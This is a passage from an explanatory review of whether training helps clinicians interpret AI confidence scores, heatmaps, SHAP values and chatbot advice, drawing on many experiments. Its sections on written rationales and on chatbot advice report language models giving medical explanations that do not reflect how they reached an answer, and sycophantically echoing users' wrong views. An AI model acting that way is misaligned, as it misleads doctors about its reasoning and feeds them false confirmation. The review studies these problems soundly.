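### Whether people can learn to reason with probabilities

The best-supported lesson is to turn percentages into counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies, as in the example of 1,000 people above. Across many experiments, people solved about 24% of such problems when the numbers were given as natural frequencies and 4% when they were given as probabilities. On harder problems, with several possible test results or diagnoses, natural frequencies raised medical students' share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points.

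Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of people get the answer wrong, partly because many convert the counts back into percentages before calculating. This suggests that people need to learn the method as well as see the right numbers.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a computer tutorial in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). It taught some people to translate probabilities into natural frequencies and others to put the probabilities into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Both groups could apply the method they learned to new problems, but the group that learned to use frequencies improved more at first and retained the skill better.

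The skill can also transfer to harder problems. In another experiment, people learned to use natural frequencies on simple problems with one test and two possible diagnoses. They then solved 40% of problems in which the test had three possible results, and 81% of problems with two tests. The 81% result is encouraging for medicine, where doctors routinely combine several findings, though real findings are rarely as well quantified as in an exercise.

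These exercises have one correct answer and supply every number needed to reach it. Forecasting is closer to professional work, because nobody knows the right probability. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour and taught people to avoid common errors in judging probabilities. Over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's.

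The Brier score measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. In its simplest form, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a modest gain overall but a large one for an hour's work.

Mellers et al. (2014), an earlier report from the same tournaments, found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution. Resolution, the forecaster's counterpart to discrimination, is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Training that only made people more cautious could have improved calibration by pulling their forecasts towards 50%, but it would not have improved resolution. The tournaments are therefore the strongest evidence that a short course can improve judgement under real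 uncertainty. However, the forecasters were producing their own probabilities, and a person may become better at this without learning when to doubt a probability from software.

Research on hurricane forecasts comes closer to the problem of reading someone else's uncertainty display. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a widening cone that shows where the centre of a storm will probably go. According to *Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), a research review for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, forecasters draw a circle around the predicted position at each future time, large enough to contain two thirds of their forecast errors over a five-year period. The cone is the area that these circles cover. The storm's centre should therefore fall outside the circle for any given time in about a third of forecasts.

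Many people misread the hurricane forecast cone. Some think it shows the area the storm will damage, and others think the storm will grow as the cone widens. Older versions had a line down the middle, which many took as the storm's actual path. Before Hurricane Charley struck south-west Florida in 2004, the line pointed to Tampa Bay. The National Weather Service later interviewed about 100 people in the area the storm hit. Over 90% had heard that it was heading for Tampa, and did not realise it could affect them until it was too late to prepare. In 2016, the service found that many of its partner organisations, like the public, still took the cone for the area of impact.

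Explaining the graphic has had mixed results. In two experiments with non-experts, participants who were told what the cone's parts meant showed fewer misconceptions than the others when asked directly. But when participants predicted how much damage the storm would do in different places, the explanation lowered their predictions in only one of the two experiments. Individuals also differed widely in how they used the graphic, which the averages did not show. A course on AI scores could easily have the same result, with professionals defining a confidence score correctly but using it as they did before.

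None of these experiments used an AI's output, so they can't show whether training makes people more likely to switch to correct advice or resist wrong advice. The natural-frequency courses teach people what to do with a base rate, a sensitivity and a specificity, but a radiologist looking at "82%" may have none of these. No experiment seems to have taught professionals to adjust a score for their own patients, to tell the two kinds of model uncertainty apart or to avoid double counting. The evidence supports teaching the arithmetic, but it doesn't establish whether professionals would use it at work.

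### Changing the display instead of training the user

Developers could make some of this training unnecessary by designing displays that need less interpretation. In the skin-cancer experiment, Cao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four displays. The first showed only the AI's answer. The second also showed the network's raw confidence, such as 82. The third showed the calibrated figure for the same image, such as 72. The fourth gave that figure as a frequency: the AI would call 72 of 100 such images benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

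| Display | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the people who saw frequencies took the AI's confidence into account when deciding whether to switch. They also became less sure, on average, when they and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, whereas people who saw no score or the raw percentage became more sure. Calibration alone made no clear difference, which is unsurprising because it changed the displayed figure by only about eight points on average.

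No display reduced overreliance. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. Across all four groups, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer at the same rate when it was right (154 of 289 cases, 53%) as when it was wrong (46 of 86, 53%).

One reason is that the network's confidence did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its raw confidence averaged about 90% on the 12 images it got right and 80% on the three it got wrong, including the melanoma it called benign with 94% confidence. Someone who followed the score would have accepted that error.

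The wording of the frequency display may also explain part of its effect. The second number in the displayed sentence is 100 times the square of the AI's confidence, so it is 90 when the confidence is 95% and 36 when it is 60%. Readers who paid attention to this number would have seen much larger swings than readers of a percentage, and could have reacted to them without understanding the score any better. They did not report understanding it better. The experiment had only about 12 people in each group, all laypeople, so it justifies testing frequency displays on professionals but not adopting them.

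An earlier experiment described by Cao and colleagues gives designers reason to be cautious about adding numbers. People relied on an AI more when they saw a figure for its accuracy, even when that figure was 50%, no better than chance on the task. In Cao and colleagues' own data, participants who said they were more familiar with statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Switching would usually have helped them, since the AI was right on 80% of the images and they were right on 53% by themselves. But the result also suggests that teaching statistics could make people rely on the AI more in general without helping them tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

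Hurricane forecasters have been changing their display for two decades. The National Hurricane Center removed the centre line from its default map in 2009, and in 2011 it added a note that the forecast cone does not show the size of the storm. The weather service's review of Hurricane Matthew in 2016 found that people were still focusing on the line and misreading the cone. Researchers at Florida State University have since tested a version that adds coloured areas for storm watches and warnings. According to FSU, it helped people identify the areas under a watch but did not change how much risk they perceived, and the belief that a wider cone means a bigger storm was hard to change.

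A better display could do much of the arithmetic for AI scores. The software could correct for the base rate at a particular clinic and show 17% instead of 50%, or add a warning when the models in an ensemble give conflicting results. Double counting is harder to prevent because the software has no record of what the radiologist has already noticed. The radiologist could enter a probability first, and the software could then combine the two estimates. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might respond strategically, perhaps by adjusting their estimates to get the result they want. They analyse the system only for radiologists who do not do this and leave the strategic response for future work.

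## What a professional must learn to read an explanation

A professional can often compare an explanation with what they already know, such as where a tumour lies or which blood results look abnormal, but this only shows whether the two agree. To learn anything about the model, they also need to know how the software produced the explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision aids. More than 80% tested techniques that explain a finished model from outside, such as Grad-CAM heatmaps and SHAP values.

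### How software makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM is the method behind the heatmaps in the Milan mammography study. An image-reading network converts an image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turn the last stack of grids into a heatmap in three steps:

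1. The software takes one diagnosis and calculates how much its score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. The average change for a grid becomes that grid's weight.
2. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the results, cell by cell.
3. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result over the original image and colours it.

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with the values 3 and 2 gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.1 and appears in colour. A cell with the values 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which becomes zero, so it stays blank even though the network detected a pattern there that lowered the score. A radiologist would therefore be wrong to assume that the model overlooked every blank area of the heatmap.

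Heatmaps are also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues describe networks with grids of 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would cover a square 2.5 cm across, so the edge of a coloured patch does not mark the edge of a tumour.

The software can draw a heatmap for any diagnosis the network scores, even if the score is only 3%. A heatmap for pneumonia shows which areas of the image raised the pneumonia score. Similarly, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers the cat and the heatmap for "dog" covers the dog.

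### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed, while a plausible one matches what an expert expects to see. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a teaching review for radiologists, mentions models that learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. If such a model's heatmap covered the drain, it would be faithful but implausible. It would also be very useful, because a radiologist could see from it that the model may miss an untreated collapsed lung. If the heatmap covered the lung instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and a radiologist would have no reason to suspect a problem.

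Radiologists can judge a heatmap's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned parameters of a network that recognised objects in photographs with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so any heatmap that reflected that learning should have changed.

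Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same. With some other methods the numbers changed, but a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers. The maps that changed least looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has learned nothing about the objects in the picture.

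Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but classified new ones no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays with eight methods. Grad-CAM passed again. XRAI produced the most plausible maps, which matched the areas of disease better than any other method's, but it failed the test of faithfulness because its maps changed too little when the researchers scrambled the network.

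Arun and colleagues also averaged the places where pneumonia had appeared in earlier X-rays and used the result as the same mask for every patient. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the diseased area, the mask scored 0.465. Among the heatmap methods, only XRAI did better, at 0.519. A network trained to locate pneumonia scored 0.596. A heatmap that highlights the correct part of the chest may therefore show little more than where pneumonia usually occurs.

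The scrambling test also has weaknesses. Guided Backpropagation failed it on photographs but passed on chest X-rays, where Arun and colleagues used a different pass mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Nobody knows what the correct heatmap would look like, so the test itself can't be checked. A pass shows that the heatmap depends on what the model learned, but the heatmap could still describe that poorly.

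Doctors will not run such tests themselves. A course could teach them to ask which method their software uses and whether anyone has tested it on similar images. They should ask again after an update, because retraining a network can change its heatmaps. Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on one of the two X-ray datasets, and with six of the eight methods, the two copies produced heatmaps that were more different than alike.

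### SHAP values

Suppose a decision aid predicts that a hospital patient has a 24% risk of dying, and the average prediction is 10%. The display lists lactate (a blood marker that rises in severe illness) at +12 percentage points, age at +5 and blood pressure at −3. These SHAP values account for the whole difference between this patient and the average:

10 + 12 + 5 − 3 = 24

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method. The software starts with the average prediction, reveals the patient's details to the model one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The order can matter, because a high lactate might raise the predicted risk more in an old patient than in a young one. SHAP therefore averages each detail's contribution over every possible order. In this example, blood pressure lowers the prediction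 by 3 points whenever it comes in, and leaving it aside gives these figures:

| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | +9 (from 10 to 19) | +8 (from 19 to 27) |
| Age, then lactate | +15 (from 12 to 27) | +2 (from 10 to 12) |
| Average | +12 | +5 |

The values also depend on the comparison group. If the developers had used intensive-care patients with an average prediction of 30%, the same patient's prediction would still be 24%, but the contributions would add up to −6 instead of +14. A doctor cannot interpret "+12" without knowing which average the tool uses as its starting point. Some tools calculate contributions in log-odds instead of percentage points, and these do not add up to the percentage on the screen.

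SHAP values add up to the model's output whether or not that output is right. If somebody typed in the wrong lactate result, the chart would explain the resulting wrong prediction just as neatly, but it would also show the doctor which result to check. If the doctor knows that the patient's lactate is high only because of a recent seizure, and the model had no record of the seizure, the doctor has good reason to think that 24% is too high. Helping the doctor add knowledge that the model lacks is probably the best use of the display.

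The values also don't show what causes what. Lowering the patient's lactate would not necessarily reduce the risk by 12 points, or at all. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated data on software subscriptions. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product most used it more, reported more bugs and renewed more often. Bug reports were therefore useful for predicting renewals, but adding bugs to the product would reduce them.

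A medically important factor can also have a low value. Creatinine and eGFR both measure kidney function, and doctors calculate eGFR largely from creatinine. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between such related measurements. A doctor who sees two small bars might conclude that the patient's kidneys hardly affected the prediction, although the bars could add up to the largest contribution on the chart.

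### Written rationales from language models

A language model can give a diagnosis and then several sentences of reasons. It generates both by producing likely text, without consulting a record of its computation. The reasons may therefore describe how a doctor would reach the diagnosis rather than how the model did.

Researchers test this by changing the input or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which cues in the prompt influenced a model's answers but never appeared in its explanations. Other researchers used medical questions, removing the steps of a rationale one at a time and counting a step as a cause of the answer only if removing it changed the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) used a test of this kind on three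 leading commercial models and found their medical explanations systematically unfaithful.

A correct answer can come with an unfaithful explanation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This can happen when a model has effectively memorised an answer, because it will give that answer even if its stated reasons are changed or removed. Testing faithfulness by removing a stated reason may also underestimate it, since a model with three good reasons for a diagnosis may reach the same answer without one of them.

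A professional can still use a written rationale by treating it as a list of claims to check. If it mentions fluid around the left lung, for example, a radiologist can look for the fluid in the image. If it isn't there, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the AI's answer. Even if every claim is true, the radiologist still has to ask whether the findings support the diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues found that an otherwise accurate explanation can lead doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis.

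### What a course for radiologists might contain

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* is a good example of what such a course could cover. The review assumes no programming knowledge. It explains each type of display and usually adds a short note on what radiologists should know. For displays of similar cases, for instance, it tells them to check whether the reference cases represent the relevant patients. It also advises them to confirm a finding independently even when the heatmap is in the right place.

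Some of the review's most practical advice concerns conflicting explanations. Small differences are normal because each method defines importance differently. But if one method highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the edge of the image, something may be wrong with the explanations or the model. Radiologists should not pick the explanation that fits their own view, since this would only confirm what they already believed. The review advises them to consult the validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and make their own judgement without deferring to either explanation. During a busy shift, only the last step is likely to help with the patient at hand. Radiologists can also notice a conflict only if the software shows more than one explanation.

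The review advises radiologists to ask whether the model is focusing on the correct region, but also warns that a heatmap in the correct region does not show that the explanation is valid. Both pieces of advice can be right, because an absurd heatmap can be a strong sign that the AI is wrong even if a normal-looking one is almost no reassurance. Suppose an AI is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, and its heatmap highlights something absurd, such as a label on the film, in 15 of the wrong cases and 4 of the 700 right ones. The AI is then wrong in 79% of cases with an absurd heatmap (15 of 19) and 29% of cases with a normal-looking one (285 of 981), which is barely less than its overall error rate of 30%.

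Real heatmaps may be more or less informative than this, and a hospital would need its own data to find out. The review provides knowledge but no practice cases, and it does not test whether reading it changes decisions.

### What professionals ask for

Explanations such as heatmaps and SHAP values account for a single prediction, but doctors often want to know about the tool as a whole. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Before they started using the model, the pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to do, and its medical point of view, such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely. They compared this to getting a second opinion from a colleague, whose standards and habits they would already know.

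The researchers then wrote onboarding materials for a later version of the tool. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the usual performance figures did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the AI. Pathologists also needed to know where they themselves were likely to go wrong. The team found that the model was better than general pathologists at telling the two lowest grade groups apart, and that it could help them avoid grading a group 1 cancer as group 2. They turned this into a rule that a pathologist who hesitates between the two groups should consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it has chosen group 1.

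The materials also warned about errors that no human would make. The model might label half of a gland as cancer and the other half as healthy, because it had learned to match visual patterns without using any knowledge of how glands grow. Other requests were harder to meet, because a course can only teach a tool's weaknesses if somebody has measured them. When pathologists asked how well the model handled crushed tissue, the team had to relabel data before it could answer, since nobody had labelled which samples were crushed.

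Twenty pathologists studied the slides before using the AI, then received a short summary each week for eight weeks. In a survey afterwards, several said the rule had affected their decisions, and one wrote, "Due to onboarding, I also reconsidered my diagnosis". But only 9 of the 17 who completed the survey mentioned the rule.

| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
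| Mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it | 69% | 72% |

This is encouraging but does not show that the rule caused the difference. The researchers made the comparison after seeing the survey replies, and the pathologists who remembered the rule may have paid more attention to the AI in general. All the pathologists had received the materials, so the study did not compare trained with untrained users. It also reported overall accuracy, not how often pathologists followed right and wrong advice. That breakdown matters because the rule only encourages pathologists to follow the AI, which could lead them to accept a cancer grade that is too low.

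Professionals also ask for things that may not help them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers showed SHAP charts to cardiovascular staff. One clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and a brief explanation cleared up confusion about the labels and units. Some sensibly asked for normal ranges on the chart, since a bar for lactate means more to a doctor who can also see how abnormal the result is. But many liked the charts because the charts matched what they had seen in practice. A course should warn against treating such a match as a sign that the prediction is right.

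### Whether training can help with unfaithful explanations

Some critics argue that training cannot solve the problem. If a heatmap does not reflect the model's computation, even an expert cannot learn about the computation from it. A course on reading such heatmaps could make doctors more confident without making them better at judging the AI. These critics prefer models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

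Some indirect evidence supports the worry about false confidence. Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence in their diagnoses. Wysocki and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, found that explanations fed confirmation bias in a significant number of healthcare professionals, who generally liked explanations as a safety measure. Neither study tested whether a course reduces or increases false confidence.

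If a hospital knows that a heatmap is useless, it would do better to remove it from the screen than to train everyone to ignore it. A good course could teach people when to disregard an explanation, so that a radiologist who knows a method has failed the scrambling test would rely on other evidence. But this depends on people being able to ignore a bright red patch on a scan. The hurricane experiments give some reason to doubt that they can, because explaining the forecast cone corrected people's beliefs about it more reliably than it changed their predictions.

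An explanation can be useful without being faithful, though the objection also assumes otherwise. A language model's unfaithful rationale may still expose an error by mentioning a fracture that is not in the image. Conversely, a faithful heatmap may highlight the same nodule whether the model is right or wrong to call it cancer, and then it cannot help anyone tell which. Faithfulness matters more for finding out how a model works, for example whether it relies on chest drains. A course for doctors should therefore teach which features of an explanation predict errors, but this requires evidence that few products seem to have.

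### Translating the explanation instead

Developers could also translate the output into language doctors already use, so that doctors would not need to learn what a SHAP value is. In the lactate example, the software could write that the patient's predicted risk is above average mainly because of a high lactate, show the normal range beside the result, and add that lowering the lactate would not necessarily lower the risk.

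*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested a translation of this kind. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about simulated patients, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation.

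The main outcomes were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which measures whether clinicians were right to follow the advice. The study included no training in reading SHAP charts, so it cannot show whether translation works better than training.

The wording may also matter more than the content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another kind of feature attribution among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the alternative more, apparently mainly because they preferred text to charts. Text may be easier to read, but "because of a high lactate" also sounds more causal than a bar marked +12. A translation would need careful wording to avoid encouraging the causal misreading that a course on SHAP would try to prevent.

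## Experiments on instruction with lessons, tutorials and written rules

Instruction is the cheapest form of training, since one text or video can reach everybody in a hospital. Most experiments on it have tested school pupils or people recruited online, who solved puzzles or sorted pictures. These experiments can show whether learning about AI changes how people use its advice, but they are weaker evidence of how the same lesson would affect radiologists, who can often recognise an error from experience and may be less willing to defer to software.

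### General lessons about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it made students ignore correct recommendations more often.

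The study examined both kinds of error, and the result was worse than if students had become sceptical of all the advice, which would have protected them from some of the bad advice. One likely reason is that students can learn from a general text that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but not which puzzles it has got wrong.

Simply telling people to be sceptical does not seem to work either. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse over time, so scepticism should have become more useful. Yet telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it. This fits a general reluctance to follow advice, although the switch and hold rates cannot be worked out from overall performance.

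A longer course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 116 middle-school students worked on science tasks with a language model, 76 of them after a two-hour workshop. The workshop taught how these models work, why they fail, and habits such as giving the model more context and asking follow-up questions. Trained students asked follow-up questions more often than the others (59% against 28%) and judged more accurately whether the model's answers were correct.

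Judging answers more accurately is close to discrimination, but if most of the answers were wrong, students who had only become more suspicious would also have judged more of them correctly. Separate figures for right and wrong answers would show whether this happened. The workshop may have worked better than the text because it taught students what to do when they were unsure, though the students' ages and the tasks also differed.

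*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested short lessons on machine learning. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results: the lessons reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task but did not affect the reliance of people who were bad at it. This makes sense, because a warning that the AI can be wrong is more useful to someone who can recognise a wrong answer. If so, professionals might gain more from such lessons than most laypeople do. But the lessons could also have reduced overreliance by making people more sceptical of the AI in general.

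He and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Chiang and a colleague taught people a more specific lesson, that a model may perform differently on data unlike its training data. This reduced overreliance on the model in such cases. A lesson that makes people doubt the AI mainly on unfamiliar cases is more promising than one that makes them doubt it everywhere. To confirm that people had become more selective, researchers would also need to check that people still followed good advice on familiar cases.

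### A tutorial on the user's own mistakes

Users can also misjudge their own ability. Those who overestimate it tend to reject good advice, and a lecture on the AI's weaknesses could make them reject more of it. Gaole He and colleagues therefore designed a tutorial to correct users' estimates of their own ability.

The researchers recruited 314 people online and analysed the results of the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered multiple-choice logic questions. In one, a physician argues that a country must have fewer ulcers than two others, since its doctors prescribe less ulcer medicine, and the participant picks the statement that would most strengthen the argument. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer and then answered again, so the researchers could measure both reliance rates. The questions came in two sets of six, and the AI was right on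 four in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right.

Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions. About half of the participants, chosen at random, took these as a tutorial. They saw the correct answers, and when they made a mistake they also read why their choice was wrong. The others got no feedback.

In the first set, people who overestimated their score switched to correct advice 27% of the time, compared with 58% for those who estimated it accurately. The table shows results for the people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, of whom 37 had underestimated it and 50 had overestimated it.

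| Group | Accuracy | Switch rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimators, before the tutorial | 73% | 68% | 72% |
| Underestimators, after | 55% | 45% | 30% |
| Overestimators, before the tutorial | 46% | 24% | 29% |
| Overestimators, after | 51% | 36% | 52% |

The underestimators got significantly worse on all three measures. The overestimators improved, but not enough to pass the strict significance threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The switch rate and the hold rate moved in the same direction, whereas general scepticism would have lowered the switch rate and raised the hold rate. The tutorial therefore appears to have improved discrimination in one group and damaged it in the other.

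He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial taught underestimators that they were better than they had thought. It also showed them an AI that was wrong on two of the four questions. They may have concluded that they were better than the AI and ignored its advice when they should have followed it.

However, chance could explain much of the pattern. Suppose somebody usually gets four questions out of six right and always estimates their score as four. If they get five right in the first set, they count as an underestimator. They will probably get about four right in the second set, so their accuracy will fall from 83% to about 67% even if the tutorial has no effect. If they get three right in the first set, they count as an overestimator and will probably improve. This effect, regression to the mean, occurs in any study that sorts people by a noisy score and then tests them again.

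The figures before the tutorial seem to result from this sorting. A hold rate of 29% means that overestimators gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 71% of the time, but they accepted correct advice only 24% of the time. Few people would consistently prefer wrong advice, but a group selected partly for low scores will contain many who did so by chance on these questions. The hold rates are also very noisy, since each set contained only two pieces of wrong advice.

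Ruling out chance would require comparing these groups with the under- and overestimators who had no tutorial, but the paper gives before-and-after figures only for people who took it. When it compares everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, it finds no significant effect on accuracy or on either reliance rate in the second set. To explain this, He and colleagues think that opposite effects in the two groups may have cancelled out. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that the tutorial had little effect on reliance.

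### Lessons on what people and AI do well

He and colleagues recommend that future tutorials show the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both the user and the AI. Marc Pinski, Martin Adam and Alexander Benlian used a text of this kind in a 2023 experiment, reprinted in Pinski's dissertation. Participants read that people are good at complex perception and social intelligence but prone to overconfidence and confirmation bias, and that AI is good at finding patterns but can only choose among the categories it has learned. They then had to summarise the text in two sentences.

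Pinski (2024) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* that 111 online workers classified eight photographs, some after reading the text and some without it. For each photograph, they could use their own answer or delegate the decision to an AI. Readers delegated 62.3% of decisions, compared with 48.2% in the control group. People who delegated more scored higher. According to the statistical model, an increase in delegation of this size would raise accuracy by about three percentage points.

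The experiment cannot show whether readers learned when to delegate. The researchers deliberately picked photographs that people find hard, such as those of similar dog breeds, and participants' own answers were right only 28% of the time. Delegating more was therefore a good policy on almost any photograph, and the instruction "use the AI" alone might have worked just as well. Participants also chose whether to delegate without first weighing specific advice against their own answer, so the study has no switch or hold rate.

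The text increased delegation, but the evidence that it made readers more discerning about which tasks to delegate is very weak. Pinski argues that it did. Participants rated how well each task suited humans and how well it suited AI, and the dissertation reports that these ratings predicted delegation significantly better among readers. But the estimated effects are almost identical in the two groups. The effect of the human rating was −0.099 for readers and −0.082 for non-readers, and the effect of the AI rating was 0.101 for readers and 0.085 for non-readers. Given the reported margins of error, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

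Readers were also less inclined to keep using AI, even though they had just used it more. An evaluator who had asked only about intentions, using a questionnaire, would have concluded that the text discouraged AI use.

### Written rules about one system

The lessons so far covered AI in general or the user's own skill. In *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) developed a cognitive tutorial, a lesson that teaches users how one particular system behaves. Learners study a rule card, practise on examples with feedback, and then take a test in which they also rate their confidence on some items.

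The main alternative is example-based training, in which learners see cases and work out the pattern themselves. Suppose software often mistakes a handwritten 4 for a 9 when the top of the 4 is closed. Someone who sees ten of these mistakes might notice the closed tops, but might equally blame thick lines or slanted writing. Instructors can name the feature directly on a rule card. The rule is abstract without examples, and Linja favours combining rules and examples.

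Linja compared training methods in four studies of software that reads handwritten digits. The rule cards gave two rules for each of four pairs of digits (3 and 2, 1 and 5, 0 and 6, 4 and 9). Three of the studies rotated the training methods across the pairs so that no method would look better just because it was used with the easiest digits.

The fifth study applied the method to Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. Linja collected problems that drivers had reported on social media, sorted them into categories and wrote two rule cards about lanes and two about the car approaching too timidly. Participants predicted what the car would do and rated their trust in it before the study, after the training and after the test. Using drivers' reports is a practical way to write a lesson when the manufacturer has not published a list of weaknesses, although drivers probably report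 dramatic failures more often than ordinary ones.

Linja concludes that the method benefits AI users and can be adapted to other systems, and offers sample rule cards for a virtual assistant and for facial recognition. But all five studies measured accuracy as how well people predicted what the software would do. None measured the switch rate or the hold rate, so they cannot show whether rule cards improve discrimination or only make people more sceptical.

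Whether predicting the AI's behavior helps people decide when to follow it depends on what else they know. People can usually read handwritten digits themselves, so someone who expects the software to read a closed 4 as a 9 would probably have rejected that answer anyway. A driver who knows that the car tends to hesitate at a certain kind of junction can see one ahead and has time to prepare to take over.

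A radiologist often cannot see the right answer, and learning to predict what a tool will flag does not always help in judging which flags are wrong. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans as suspicious, 40 of the flags are wrong, and 40 of the flagged scans show an old scar. A radiologist who learns that the tool tends to flag scars can predict many of its flags. If 30 of the 40 flags on scars are wrong and 10 of the other 60, this rule is very useful, because a flag on a scar is wrong 75% of the time and any other flag about 17% of the time. If instead 16 of the 40 flags on scars are wrong and 24 of the other 60, both kinds are wrong 40% of the time. The radiologist can predict the tool's flags just as well, but the rule does not help in deciding which ones to reject.

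A rule card for professionals should therefore state both what the AI will do when the pattern appears and how often it is wrong. The rule Cai's team gave pathologists for the two lowest cancer grades was closer to this, because the team based it on a comparison of the model's accuracy with that of general pathologists.

### Lessons on asking a chatbot for advice

A chatbot's advice can depend on what the user has already told it, because language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong (sycophancy). A course for chatbot users may therefore have to cover how to ask for advice as well as how to judge it.

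Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, compared two kinds of video training in 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by importance in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it. Everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. One group then watched a video with general tips on writing clear prompts, while the other watched one that taught them to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

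The second group's training did not make their final rankings significantly more accurate than those of the group with general tips. However, the odds that the chatbot would repeat a user's wrong item at exactly the same rank fell by about three quarters relative to the general group. The overall share of users' errors that reappeared somewhere in the chatbot's advice did not fall significantly. The second group had also started higher on a related measure of mirroring, so regression to the mean may explain part of the improvement.

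The study did not measure the two reliance rates, and both groups had some training, so it cannot show what either video achieved compared with no training. Still, sycophancy could also affect professionals. A doctor who tells a chatbot "I think this is pneumonia" and is told that it probably is may take the reply for a second opinion. If the chatbot has mostly echoed the doctor, the reply adds little evidence, and treating it as independent would be another case of double counting. A doctor could reduce this risk by describing the findings without naming a diagnosis.

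### Teaching people to read a particular explanation
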